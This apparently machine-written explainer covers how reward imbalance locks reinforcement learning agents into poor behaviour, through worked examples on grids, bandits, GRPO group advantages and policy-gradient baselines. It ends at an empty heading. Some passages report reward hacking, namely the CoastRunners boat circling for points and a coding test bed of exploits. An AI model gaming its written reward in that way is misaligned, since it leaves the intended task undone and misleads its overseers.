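# Reward Imbalance and Stable but Maladaptive Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning Agents

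## What it means for a learning agent to be stuck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward, without being shown the right action. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and large language models this way. An agent can get stuck in steady but poor behaviour, such as standing still or going round in circles, that further training does not change. Unbalanced rewards are often part of the cause. For example, the penalties may outweigh the gains, or a small reward nearby may keep the agent from finding a larger one further off.

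### Rewards, policies and updates

At each step the agent finds itself in some state, meaning its current situation, and picks an action. The environment answers with a reward and a new state. One complete run, from a starting state to an end such as a win or a crash, is an episode. The agent's task is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

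G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. A value estimate is its learned guess of the return that follows from a state or an action. Q-learning, a standard method for beginners, stores one such estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and corrects it after each step:

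Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The term in brackets measures how far the old estimate was from what just happened, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that gap the update closes.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) teaches Q-learning on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal, in the opposite corner, gives a reward of +10. Two pits give −10 and end the episode, and every ordinary step gives −0.1. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.3, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and all estimates start at zero. When the agent first reaches the goal, its estimate for that last move rises to 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it later moves onto the same square next to the goal, the estimate for that move becomes 0.3 × (−0.1 + 0.95 × 3), about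 0.83. The value of the goal spreads backwards like this, one square per visit, but only once the agent has reached the goal.

Programmers commonly use an ε-greedy rule to keep such an agent from always choosing the action with the highest estimate. The agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes that action.

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities directly. In the simplest version each action has a preference H(a), and a softmax formula turns preferences into probabilities: π(a) is e^H(a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. After the agent tries action a and receives reward r, the update is

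H(a) ← H(a) + α (r − b)(1 − π(a))

while the preferences for all other actions move the opposite way. The number b is the baseline, often the average reward so far, and r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so a reward of 1 encourages an action when the baseline is 0 and discourages it when the baseline is 3.

With two actions, this rule pushes the agent towards the better one with an average strength proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of choosing it. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so a stuck agent that has nearly abandoned the better action relearns it about twenty-five times more slowly than an undecided one.

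### Comparing attempts with each other

Language models that learn to solve mathematics or coding problems often get their baseline from a group of attempts at the same problem. The best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath project. It gives each attempt the advantage

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

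Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes answers like the successful one more likely.

Now suppose all four fail. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting the resulting 0/0 advantage to zero. Since the update multiplies each attempt's gradient by its advantage, the model learns nothing from the four attempts. Four successes give the same result, as would four rewards of −5. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExTra* that this wastes training on both very easy and very hard problems. Only the KL penalty, a separate term that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, can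 still change the model on such a problem.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts agree. If only one of sixteen attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.9, but if none succeed, every attempt gets an advantage of zero.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) presents this as a virtue, a natural curriculum that concentrates learning on problems at the edge of the model's ability. That is fair as long as the edge keeps moving, but when the model always fails a problem, the same property leaves the failure uncorrected. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a case consistent with this, in which GRPO training on 30 prompts produced no learning and the set had to be enlarged to 1,000.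 The paper attributes this to each of the 30 prompts being repeated about 80 times and no longer contributing to training once its attempts all scored alike. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report how many groups had reached that point.

### Ways in which rewards can be lopsided

"Reward imbalance" is a general term here for lopsidedness in the rewards an agent learns from. It takes several forms, and a single task can have more than one.

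- Sign and offset: all the rewards may be negative, or all positive, or a designer may have added the same constant to every one.
- Penalties against gains: a pit that costs 100 next to a goal that pays 10 makes most early exploration look like a mistake.
- Distance in time: on Jueng's grid the nearest pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight.
- Skew: an action may disappoint nearly every time and pay enormously once in a while, so that a handful of trials misjudges it.
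- Relative weight: when a reward adds up several terms, one of them can drown the rest.

There is no established theory called "reward imbalance". *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) uses the term only for cases where one of two reward sources overwhelms the other, as when an agent with a strong reward for toast and a weak one for cake makes only toast. Related ideas are studied separately under other names. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies the "hot stove effect", in which learners avoid options that have gone badly and so never find out that they judged them too harshly. *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (2021) describes a "Boring Policy Trap", in which a Q-learner settles on the option with the steadiest payoff and then samples little else. Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, describes "policy collapse",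 a stable and very poor state of inaction or repetition that follows a run of punishment.

### Lock-in

These accounts share a loop in which the policy determines which data the agent collects, and the data then confirm the policy. An agent is in lock-in when its learning rule keeps its policy in place, a better policy is available, and the agent gathers too little evidence about the better policy to switch to it.

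An agent can get stuck with only two levers to choose from. Lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B always gives 2. The agent starts with both estimates at zero, happens to pull A first, and always takes the lever with the higher estimate. A's estimate climbs towards 1 while B's stays at zero, so the agent never pulls B and never gets evidence that B is better. Random exploration quickly gets this agent unstuck. If one pull in ten is random, one in twenty lands on B. With a learning rate of 0.3, B's estimate rises above A's after two pulls of B, which happens after about forty pulls in total on average.

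An agent can stay stuck even if it occasionally tries the alternative, because the evidence it gets can be misleading. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) construct an example in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent chooses branch S or branch E and must then reproduce two out of three signals. Its internal code has only two dimensions, so two signals have to share one, which does no harm unless both appear together. Signals 1 and 2 never appear together on branch S, so an agent accustomed to S has them share a dimension. They often appear together on branch E, where the agent garbles them. The base reward is 0.5 higher on E than on S, but with this code the agent earns −0.5 on E and 0 on S. If it had stayed on E and refitted its code, it would have earned +0.5.

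Shi and colleagues prove that an agent which starts out choosing E less than about 38 per cent of the time gradually returns to S and stays there, even though it refits its code perfectly at every moment and has exact information about each branch's current reward. The agent stays trapped even under a rule that forces it to keep choosing E with some small probability, because this gives it ample evidence of E's current reward but none of the reward E would give after practice. The model is very small and built for this purpose, but in their experiments with neural networks, agents that began with different preferences also ended up ranking the same two options in opposite orders.

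In this example, learning pushes the agent back whenever it strays. A language model whose attempts all fail is also locked in, but because reward doesn't push it in any direction. Theorists also describe a third situation as a trap, but it is not lock-in. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap as a state that the agent can enter but never leave, as when a robot drives off a cliff. The environment has then removed the better option, whereas in lock-in that option remains open and the agent's own learning keeps the agent from reaching it.

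### Two kinds of trap

A policy can be better by the reward as the designer wrote it, or better by what the designer intended. The lever agent fails by the written reward, since B gives more reward. It is in a learning trap, where behaviour is poor even by the written reward and persists because the agent lacks the data or the gradient to improve. In a reward-optimal trap, the bad behaviour maximises the written reward. The agent may learn flawlessly and still do the wrong thing, because experience under that reward never provides evidence for the intended behaviour.

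The standard example of a reward-optimal trap comes from December 2016, when OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

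OpenAI did not report a calculation of the best possible policy for the game, but it did report that circling scored more than anyone can get by completing the course normally. A better learner might therefore have found a higher-scoring loop, but it would have had no reason to finish the race. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra meant to guide the agent, which had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which opens with the boat, proves that across all possible randomised policies, a stand-in reward can be safe from this kind of exploitation only in the trivial case where it or the true reward is constant. Researchers now look for the same behaviour in language models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test bed of about 750 coding problems and 26 types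 of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the team expected.

The two traps can look identical from the outside. Jueng shows this by changing only the reward for falling into a pit on the grid. Q-learning ended in a pit in all ten runs when the reward was +5, and in all ten when it was +20. To tell the cases apart, Jueng computed the best policy exactly, which is possible because the grid is so small. With γ = 0.95, the eight-step route to the goal is worth 6.38 from the start and a +5 pit is worth about 4.0, so falling into the pit is a mistake under the written reward. The pit is close and ends the episode, so the agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth, even though 30 per cent of its moves are random. A +20 pit is worth 16.86, so the agent is right to choose it. The pit becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng admits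 to first misreading the +5 case as an agent exploiting a bad reward.

| Pit reward | What the agent learns | Best policy under that reward | Kind of trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | Enter a pit (10 of 10 runs) | Walk to the goal | Learning trap |
| +20 | Enter a pit (10 of 10 runs) | Enter the nearest pit | Reward-optimal trap |

The remedy depends on the diagnosis. More exploration, more data or a better algorithm can free the agent at +5 without a change to the reward. At +20 these measures only make the agent dive more reliably, so somebody has to change the reward. For the boat, OpenAI suggested imitating human players, letting people judge the agent's episodes, or inferring a more sensible reward from many similar games. It did not suggest longer training, and all three of its proposals replace or correct the score the agent learns from.

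Few real tasks permit an exact calculation of the best policy. If anyone can exhibit a policy that earns more by the written reward, the agent is not at the optimum, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is. Even a successful repair may not show whether the agent was stuck. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case. Its agent tuned a search program by choosing how many candidate solutions to generate per round. The reward was the improvement in the solution minus the number of candidates evaluated, and the second term dominated, so the agent settled on the smallest setting everywhere. Raising the share of random actions from 20 to as much as 50 per cent barely helped. Subtracting 3 from every reward helped much more. On problems of size 100, it cut the average search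 from 644 evaluations to 542, close to the 531 of a near-optimal policy.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the agent had explored too little and that the subtraction made it try other settings, which would make this a learning trap. But subtracting a constant every round also reduces the total reward for long searches more than for short ones. Because later penalties were discounted, a policy with small penalties in each round but many rounds may have scored better under the original reward than it should have. In that case, the subtraction also corrected the reward.

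## How bad early experience goes uncorrected

When an agent underrates an option, it avoids that option and so receives no rewards that could raise its estimate. Overestimates do get corrected, because the agent keeps choosing the option and the disappointing rewards bring its estimate down. Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and, as Fujikawa notes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, never jumps on a stove again, even a cold one.

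This can happen even to an agent that averages its rewards without error, because it may stop sampling an option when its results are poor and be left with a lopsided sample. Denrell and March conclude that learners come to disfavour risky options and new ones, and that an observer may mistake the result for a cautious temperament. They also found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the effect, since such a learner is less consistent in repeating what has worked. However, it also stays longer with options that really are bad.

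### Trying an option less often is enough

The original theory assumed that a learner drops a disappointing option altogether. Denrell later showed that the bias remains even if the learner just tries that option less often. In his illustration, an option's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two rewards. If their average is above zero, it draws ten more, and otherwise it draws one more. It then averages all the rewards it has drawn.

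Suppose the first two rewards average +1, so their sum is 2. The ten further draws add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the expected final average after one more draw is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start has four times as much weight in the final average. Across all learners, the final average is −0.141 instead of 0, and 58.7 per cent end below zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large.

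The general rule is short. Let x̄ be the average of the first k rewards, n the number of later ones, and w = k/(k + n) the weight of the first batch in the final average. Then

bias = Cov(x̄, w)

If better starts lead to more tries, w is small when x̄ is large, so the covariance is negative. This holds for any reward distribution with a finite mean. Denrell proves a similar result for learners that give recent rewards more weight, as Q-learning with a fixed learning rate does. The bias of a plain average fades with more samples, but an agent that has almost stopped sampling gathers them slowly.

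Standard algorithms have the same bias. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* for greedy and ε-greedy choice, and even for a method that favours rarely tried options. In a simple example, two levers each pay 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A greedy agent pulls each once, then pulls the one that paid more, choosing the first lever if they tie. After these three pulls, the first lever's expected average is 0.4375, below its true value of 0.5. In the paper's longer simulations, the best lever's bias soon vanished under the method that favours rarely tried options. Under greedy choice, the bias levelled off below zero because some runs had abandoned that lever for good.

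Their result applies to a fixed option at a fixed time. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that choosing which option to report, or when to stop, based on good results pushes the average up, so the net bias can go either way. The option an agent currently favours may therefore well look better than it is, while those it has neglected look worse than they are.

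Bad early experience can also go uncorrected in a Bayesian learner, which starts from a prior (a distribution of what such options are typically worth) and discounts small samples. Denrell proves that if the prior and the rewards are both normal, and the number of later tries rises strictly with the first belief, more than half of the learners end with a belief below the prior mean. In his simulations, with a prior variance of 1, the share was 53.4 per cent when the reward variance was 1 and 57.7 per cent when it was 5. He also proves that the final belief, averaged over all learners and all the options they might face, equals the prior mean for any distributions and any rule linking the first belief to the number of later tries. Both results hold because the many low beliefs rest on few samples and stay close to the prior mean, while the fewer high ones lie further from it.

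Denrell describes this majority as underestimating the option, which is true only relative to the prior mean. Each learner's belief is below the true value of its own option exactly half the time, because its remaining uncertainty is normally distributed around that belief. A Bayesian learner with a correct prior is therefore not systematically wrong about its own option, but if it acts greedily, it can still leave a good option and never return.

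### Two levers with the same average

The distribution of rewards matters as well as their average. For example, an agent may have to choose between a safe lever, which always gives a reward of 0, and one of two risky levers. Lever A gives +3 or −1 with equal chance. Lever B gives +99 with a chance of 2 per cent and −1 otherwise. Both risky levers average +1, so an agent with accurate estimates of these averages would always pull the risky lever.

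A greedy agent tries the risky lever once and keeps pulling it only while its average reward there is at least zero. A loss on the first pull therefore makes it stop, which happens half the time with A and 98 per cent of the time with B. Among agents that win at first, 9 per cent eventually leave A after a run of losses, and about 20 per cent leave B.

If the agent is forced to try the risky lever on 5 per cent of its steps, the probability of a win on A is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per step, so the average wait for a win is 40 steps. For B the probability is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, so the average wait is 1,000 steps, and one agent in twenty waits about 3,000 or more. Over those 1,000 steps, an agent that always pulled B would earn about 950 more than the agent making forced tries.

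| | Lever A | Lever B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | +1 | +1 |
| Agent leaves after the first try | 50% | 98% |
| Agent leaves sooner or later, without forced tries | 54% | 98.4% |
| Average wait for a win, with 5% forced tries | 40 steps | 1,000 steps |

B's first win lifts the average back to zero or above in about 86 per cent of cases. An agent with a fixed learning rate of 0.3 fares worse. The win raises its estimate of B from about −1 to 29, but ten losses in a row bring it below zero again, and the chance of that is 82 per cent. The agent would drop A again even faster, often after a single loss, but A's next win comes soon.

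B's rewards are more spread out than A's, but their skew explains why B drives the agent away on the first try so often. A lever that pays +15 or −13 with equal chance has the same average and variance as B but no skew, and it drives the agent away on the first try only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for B. The wide spread causes harm later, and in most runs the agent eventually leaves this lever too.

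Extra initial trials help much less when the rewards are skewed. If the agent pulls the risky lever ten times before judging it, the average reward is below zero in only about 5 per cent of cases for A, but 82 per cent for B. It would take nearly 400 pulls to bring B's figure down to 5 per cent. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that greedy choice can fail in this way even when agents pool their experience. If the initial samples of the good option are all zero, every later agent may choose the bad one.

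Reversing the skew produces an error that corrects itself. Suppose B is reversed, so that the lever gives a reward of +1 98 per cent of the time and −99 otherwise, for an average of −1. After one try, 98 per cent of agents wrongly favour the lever. But because they then pull it at every step, the first −99 arrives after 50 pulls on average instead of 1,000 steps. For a while, these agents appear risk-seeking. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) formally analyses how learners that sample an option less after poor results can appear either risk-averse or risk-seeking.

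Variance in reward alone can give an agent a lasting preference for safety. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied an ε-greedy agent choosing between a lever that always gives a reward of 0 and one that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent explores less over time but never stops trying both levers. They proved that its probability of choosing the safe lever approaches 1, although nobody designed it to avoid risk.

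The proof tracks the running total of the risky lever's rewards. While the total is positive, the agent pulls that lever at almost every step, so the total changes quickly and soon falls below zero. Once it is below zero, the agent pulls the lever only when exploring, so the total hardly changes. The total is therefore negative nearly all the time. When both levers have the same average reward, avoiding the risky one doesn't reduce the agent's expected reward. In the simulations, however, the agent also avoided the risky lever for a long time when it was better on average, with rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1.2.

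Haupt and Narayanan's two remedies change the estimates. One gives more weight to rewards from choices that were unlikely when the agent made them, and the other adds a bonus for rarely tried levers. For the first remedy, dividing each reward by the square root of the choice's probability made the agent neutral towards risk in the two-lever case, but dividing by the probability itself, which removes the bias from the estimate, made it seek risk.

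### When one bad result spreads to other cases

Chance outcomes from the levers mislead the agent, but an agent can also fall into this kind of trap when every outcome is certain. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that survives extensive experience, and shows how selective attention can produce one.

Slides published by the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) summarise the task. On each turn a participant sees a package and decides whether to open it. Opening a package that is both blue and square loses 1, opening any other earns 1, and leaving it closed gives 0. Someone who opens a blue square and loses may conclude that all blue packages are bad. They then leave every blue package closed, including those that aren't square and would have earned 1. Because a closed package always gives 0, they see no result that would make them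 doubt their rule.

If colour and shape vary independently and half the packages have each feature, this rule earns 0.5 per package on average, while the correct rule earns 0.75. Opening every package also earns 0.5, so returning to that brings no improvement. The participant has to notice that shape matters too, but they have stopped opening the packages that would show it.

According to the slides, participants who saw outcomes only for the packages they opened tended to attend to one feature, whereas those who saw every outcome attended to both. This is good evidence that missing data sustain the false belief, since the packages and payoffs were the same. An earlier paper, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, used computer models of the bias to design ways to help people escape it, but in the 2018 experiments people kept falling into the trap despite several measures that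 should have helped.

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored a task with a learning trap more than adults did and learned its true structure better. Exploring such a task can reduce reward, so children may earn less than adults while they learn.

An artificial agent with a neural network can make the same kind of error, because updating its estimate for one situation also changes its estimates for similar ones. A penalty for one blue square can lower the value of everything blue. The network will learn to tell harmful blue things from harmless ones if it keeps receiving examples of both, but a policy that avoids blue things prevents this. Shi and colleagues' agent had a related problem, because its internal code suited only the branch it usually took.

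### Learners that weigh losses more than gains

So far the learner has treated good and bad news alike, and the asymmetry has come from its choices. It can also lie in the learning rule. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard form with two learning rates. With δ = r − V as the gap between the reward and the current estimate V, the update is

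V ← V + η₊δ if δ ≥ 0, and V ← V + η₋δ if δ < 0

When η₋ is larger than η₊, bad surprises move the estimate more than good ones, so a single loss can make an agent abandon a lever. Suppose an agent correctly values lever A at +1 and then loses. With η₋ = 0.3, its estimate falls to 0.4 and it keeps choosing A, but with η₋ = 0.6, the estimate falls to −0.2 and it stops.

This bias persists even with unlimited data. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that the estimate settles at an expectile instead of the average. An expectile is the point at which the rewards above it, weighted by η₊, balance the rewards below it, weighted by η₋. For an agent that weighs losses two and a half times as heavily as gains, the estimate settles at +0.14 for lever A and −0.19 for lever B. The agent keeps A and rejects B, however often it has tried them. It rejects B once η₋ is a little over twice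 η₊, but rejects A only once η₋ is more than three times η₊, so skew does harm here as well.

Forcing an agent to try an option again helps if the agent lacks data, but if its learning rule converges on the wrong value, someone has to change the rule. Favouring gains over losses can cause the opposite error. A learner that weights gains more than twice as heavily as losses would keep choosing B, but it would also never stop choosing a version of B with the sign of every payoff reversed, which averages −1.

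### Evidence from people and animals

Psychologists have asked whether people with depression or anxiety learn too much from bad outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) pooled 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients. Each study fitted a learning model to people's choices in a task with rewards or punishments.

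A conventional meta-analysis found no significant difference in the punishment learning rate, which only 14 of the studies had reported. The standardised difference was −0.037, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.306 to 0.232. Pike and Robinson then tried a new method, using each participant's fitted model to simulate that person's choices on five common tasks and fitting one set of models to all the simulated choices. By this method, patients had a punishment learning rate 0.107 standard deviations higher and a reward learning rate 0.021 lower.

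That is a small difference, and it depends on the method. The interval around it, 0.107 to 0.108, is narrow because the simulations generated so much data, and it gives little idea of how the result would vary with a new sample of patients. The method also assumes that a model fitted to one task predicts behaviour on another, and Pike and Robinson themselves say this is unlikely to be straightforwardly true. They think the result supports the idea that patients change course too quickly after a bad outcome. Even if they are right, comparing patients with controls cannot show whether the learning rate contributes to the illness or results from it.

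Anxiety also has more than one learning pattern. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, describe a study in which people with more worry and other anxious thoughts learned more from threat, while people with more physical symptoms learned more from safety.

Asymmetric learning can also be useful. In *Uncertainty and reward histories have distinct effects on decisions*, Kalhan, Magnard and colleagues (2025) analysed 14 rats choosing between two actions whose chances of reward changed every 15 to 30 trials. The rats repeated an action after a win far more readily than they switched after a loss. The pattern was strongest when one action was rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and when the rats had already found the better one. Even the better action went unrewarded one time in five, so a rat that switched after every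 loss would keep leaving the best option. Kalhan and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry may be part of an adaptive strategy. However, the sample is small, and a habit of repeating the last action would produce some of the same pattern.

It is harder to show that the hot stove effect drives a particular human choice. Fujikawa compares it with another explanation, the tendency to rely on small samples. Someone who judged lever B by its last ten results would usually undervalue it even if they saw the result of every pull, so avoidance need not be the cause. Showing people the results of options they did not choose, as in the package task, helps to distinguish the two explanations.

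### What carries over to artificial agents

The mathematics of biased sampling applies to any learner that tries an option less after bad results, whether a person, a rat or a program. The learning rates that psychologists infer from behaviour do not carry over to programs in the same way, because a programmer sets a program's rates. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same rate for good and bad surprises, so a finding about anxious patients is not evidence that an agent trained with heavy penalties has become more sensitive to them.

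Ordinary Q-learning is biased in the opposite direction, toward overestimates, because it updates each estimate using the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy numbers is often too high. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) derives bounds under which such overestimates can fade more slowly than underestimates. This bias does not correct a low estimate for an option the agent has stopped trying, because the agent no longer updates that estimate.

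Designers sometimes build in an asymmetry on purpose by training an agent to improve its worst results instead of its average. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a resulting failure, "blindness to success", in a maze with a risky short path and a safe long one. At the start, about 10 per cent of episodes reached the target by the long path. An optimiser that uses only the worst episodes leaves these successes out. Making the agent less cautious early in training let the optimiser use them, but could also lead the agent to prefer the short path. By the time the agent was made cautious again, it no longer took the long path and so could not learn it.

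Agents can also develop a milder caution without any such design. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent meant to be neutral towards risk turned out slightly averse to it. The paper suggests that noisy exploration during training was the cause, but does not test this.

Language models can also learn unevenly from good and bad results given in their prompt, without any change to their weights. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, found that models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse ones when they had chosen the option, and the reverse when they had not. The asymmetry disappeared when the task did not present the model as making the choices. Both biases favour the option the model has already chosen. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*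 (2026) reports low fitted learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.22, when the options were equally good, along with almost no randomness in choice. A model like this would not abandon an option after one loss, but it would be slow to learn that an option it had passed over was better.

Training on the task can raise the average score and still make lock-in more common. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning or worked examples to train language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-lever problems. The trained models scored close to standard algorithms on average, but they were more likely than the untrained ones to stop exploring too early and fail badly. Some learned to imitate an algorithm that keeps returning to uncertain levers, and then outscored it by dropping levers after a few poor results. The reinforcement learning episodes lasted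 only 50 pulls, which leaves little time to benefit from retrying a disappointing lever. For a model trained on the levers' own rewards, quitting early may therefore come close to maximising the training reward across many short problems, even though it leaves the model stuck on a worse lever in some.

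## How a constant added to every reward can decide what is learned

Suppose a task always lasts ten steps and its designer adds 5 to every reward. Every policy then earns 50 more than before, so the best policy stays the same. (This fails if the agent can end an episode early, because the constant then rewards or penalizes it for continuing.) An agent that already knew the value of every action would behave as before, but the constant can determine whether an agent that is still learning finds the best policy or gets stuck on a worse one.

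### Committing and second-guessing

A policy gradient agent scales each update by the advantage, r − b. Adding 5 to every reward therefore does the same as lowering a fixed baseline b by 5. Take two levers, a good one that gives a reward of 1 and a bad one that gives 0, and let p be the probability of pulling the good one. A pull of the good lever changes that lever's preference by α(1 − b)(1 − p), and a pull of the bad lever changes it by αbp. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives the average:

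p · α(1 − b)(1 − p) + (1 − p) · αbp = αp(1 − p)

The baseline cancels out on average, but the agent learns from one pull at a time, and the baseline strongly affects each individual update. With b = −1, the good lever has an advantage of 2 and the bad lever an advantage of 1, so whichever lever the agent pulls becomes more likely. With b = 2, both advantages are negative, so whichever lever it pulls becomes less likely. Every pull pushes the agent towards the good lever only when b is between 0 and 1.

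In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues call the first pattern "committal" behaviour, because the agent repeats what it has just done whether or not it was any good. An agent with a high baseline is "non-committal" because it tends to move away from the action it has just taken, so it learns more slowly but is less likely to get stuck on a poor action.

Their main experiments use the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. Let θ be the preference for the good lever, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The two possible updates are

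good lever: θ ← θ + α(1 − b)/p

bad lever: θ ← θ + αb/(1 − p)

On average, θ rises by α at every step, whatever the baseline. Chung and colleagues still found that some runs with b = −1 settled on the bad lever. They made 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and the share of runs that got stuck rose with step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent.

They also prove that an agent with a fixed negative baseline may pull the bad lever forever. If it starts at θ₀ ≤ 0, the probability of this is at least

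(1 − e^θ₀) · (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

With θ₀ = −1, the agent starts with a 27 per cent chance of pulling the good lever. If b is also −1, the bound is 0.632 × 0.667¹⁰, or about 1 per cent, for a step size of 0.1, and 0.632 × 0.865, or about 55 per cent, for a step size of 1. These are lower limits. The probability that every pull is bad, found by multiplying the chances of a bad pull at each step, is about 5 per cent for the smaller step size and 64 per cent for the larger. Each bad pull makes the next one more likely, and with large steps the good lever's probability falls sharply before the agent has had much opportunity to try it.

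Even an agent that has nearly solved the problem can get stuck on the bad lever. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the agent already pulls the good lever 99 per cent of the time. One pull of the bad lever lowers θ by 0.1/0.01 = 10, and the good lever's probability drops to about 0.4 per cent. The agent then has about a 95 per cent chance of never pulling the good lever again. The average of θ across agents still rises, even though most are stuck, because θ increases enormously for the few that pull the good lever from there.

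### Why less noise is not always better

Engineers usually choose a baseline to reduce the variance of the updates, because they expect less noise to improve learning. This works with two levers, where the baseline that minimises the variance, b = 1 − p, makes every update exactly +α.

With three levers, the agent can settle on one that isn't the best. Chung and colleagues used levers with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, which the agent initially chose with probabilities of about 0.6, 12 and 88 per cent respectively. They compared the minimum-variance baseline with one 0.5 higher and one 0.5 lower. Many runs with the lower baseline ended on the 0.7 lever, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline, but none with the higher one did. A theory based on variance would predict no difference between the higher and lower baselines, because they give exactly the same variance.

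The reason lies in the signs of the advantages. The minimum-variance baseline here is an average of the rewards in which each lever's weight is one divided by its probability, so a rare and worthless lever can drag it down. Suppose the probabilities have become 10, 85 and 5 per cent:

| Baseline | Value | Advantage of the 1 lever | Advantage of the 0.7 lever | Advantage of the 0 lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
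| Minimum variance | 0.35 | +0.65 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Average reward of the policy | 0.695 | +0.305 | +0.005 | −0.695 |
| Between the two best rewards | 0.85 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.85 |

With the minimum-variance baseline, every pull of the 0.7 lever makes the agent more likely to pull it again, and the agent pulls it 85 per cent of the time. Chung and colleagues prove that such an agent can converge to the wrong lever, while any baseline between the two best rewards leads to the right one with probability 1, despite its higher variance. That baseline is mainly of theoretical interest, since setting it requires knowing the two best rewards, which is most of what the agent has to learn.

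The effect also appears in tasks with many steps, though less clearly. In a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms, the two rooms next to the start held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room held one worth 1. When Chung and colleagues set the baseline 1 below the minimum-variance level, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal in the time allowed. An agent mostly wanders at the start of training, and a very low baseline reinforces the wandering. Agents with higher baselines earned more reward, but their policies stayed too varied to become quite optimal.

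The ordinary policy gradient, which does not divide by probability, is safer. Chung and colleagues prove that in the two-lever task it eventually finds the good lever with any baseline, although in practice it can stay near the bad one for a long time. In the four rooms, raising the ordinary policy gradient's baseline made its behaviour more varied and in one test lowered its return, so a high baseline does not always improve learning. The experiments do show that a low baseline can cause lock-in on its own, with the rewards, the task and the variance held equal.

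Another solution is to separate what the agent tries from what it currently prefers. Chung and colleagues used a separate rule to choose the levers and reweighted the rewards to correct for this. They prove that the policy then converges to the best lever with any bounded baseline, provided that no lever's chance of being tried shrinks as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps.

### How fast an agent can safely commit

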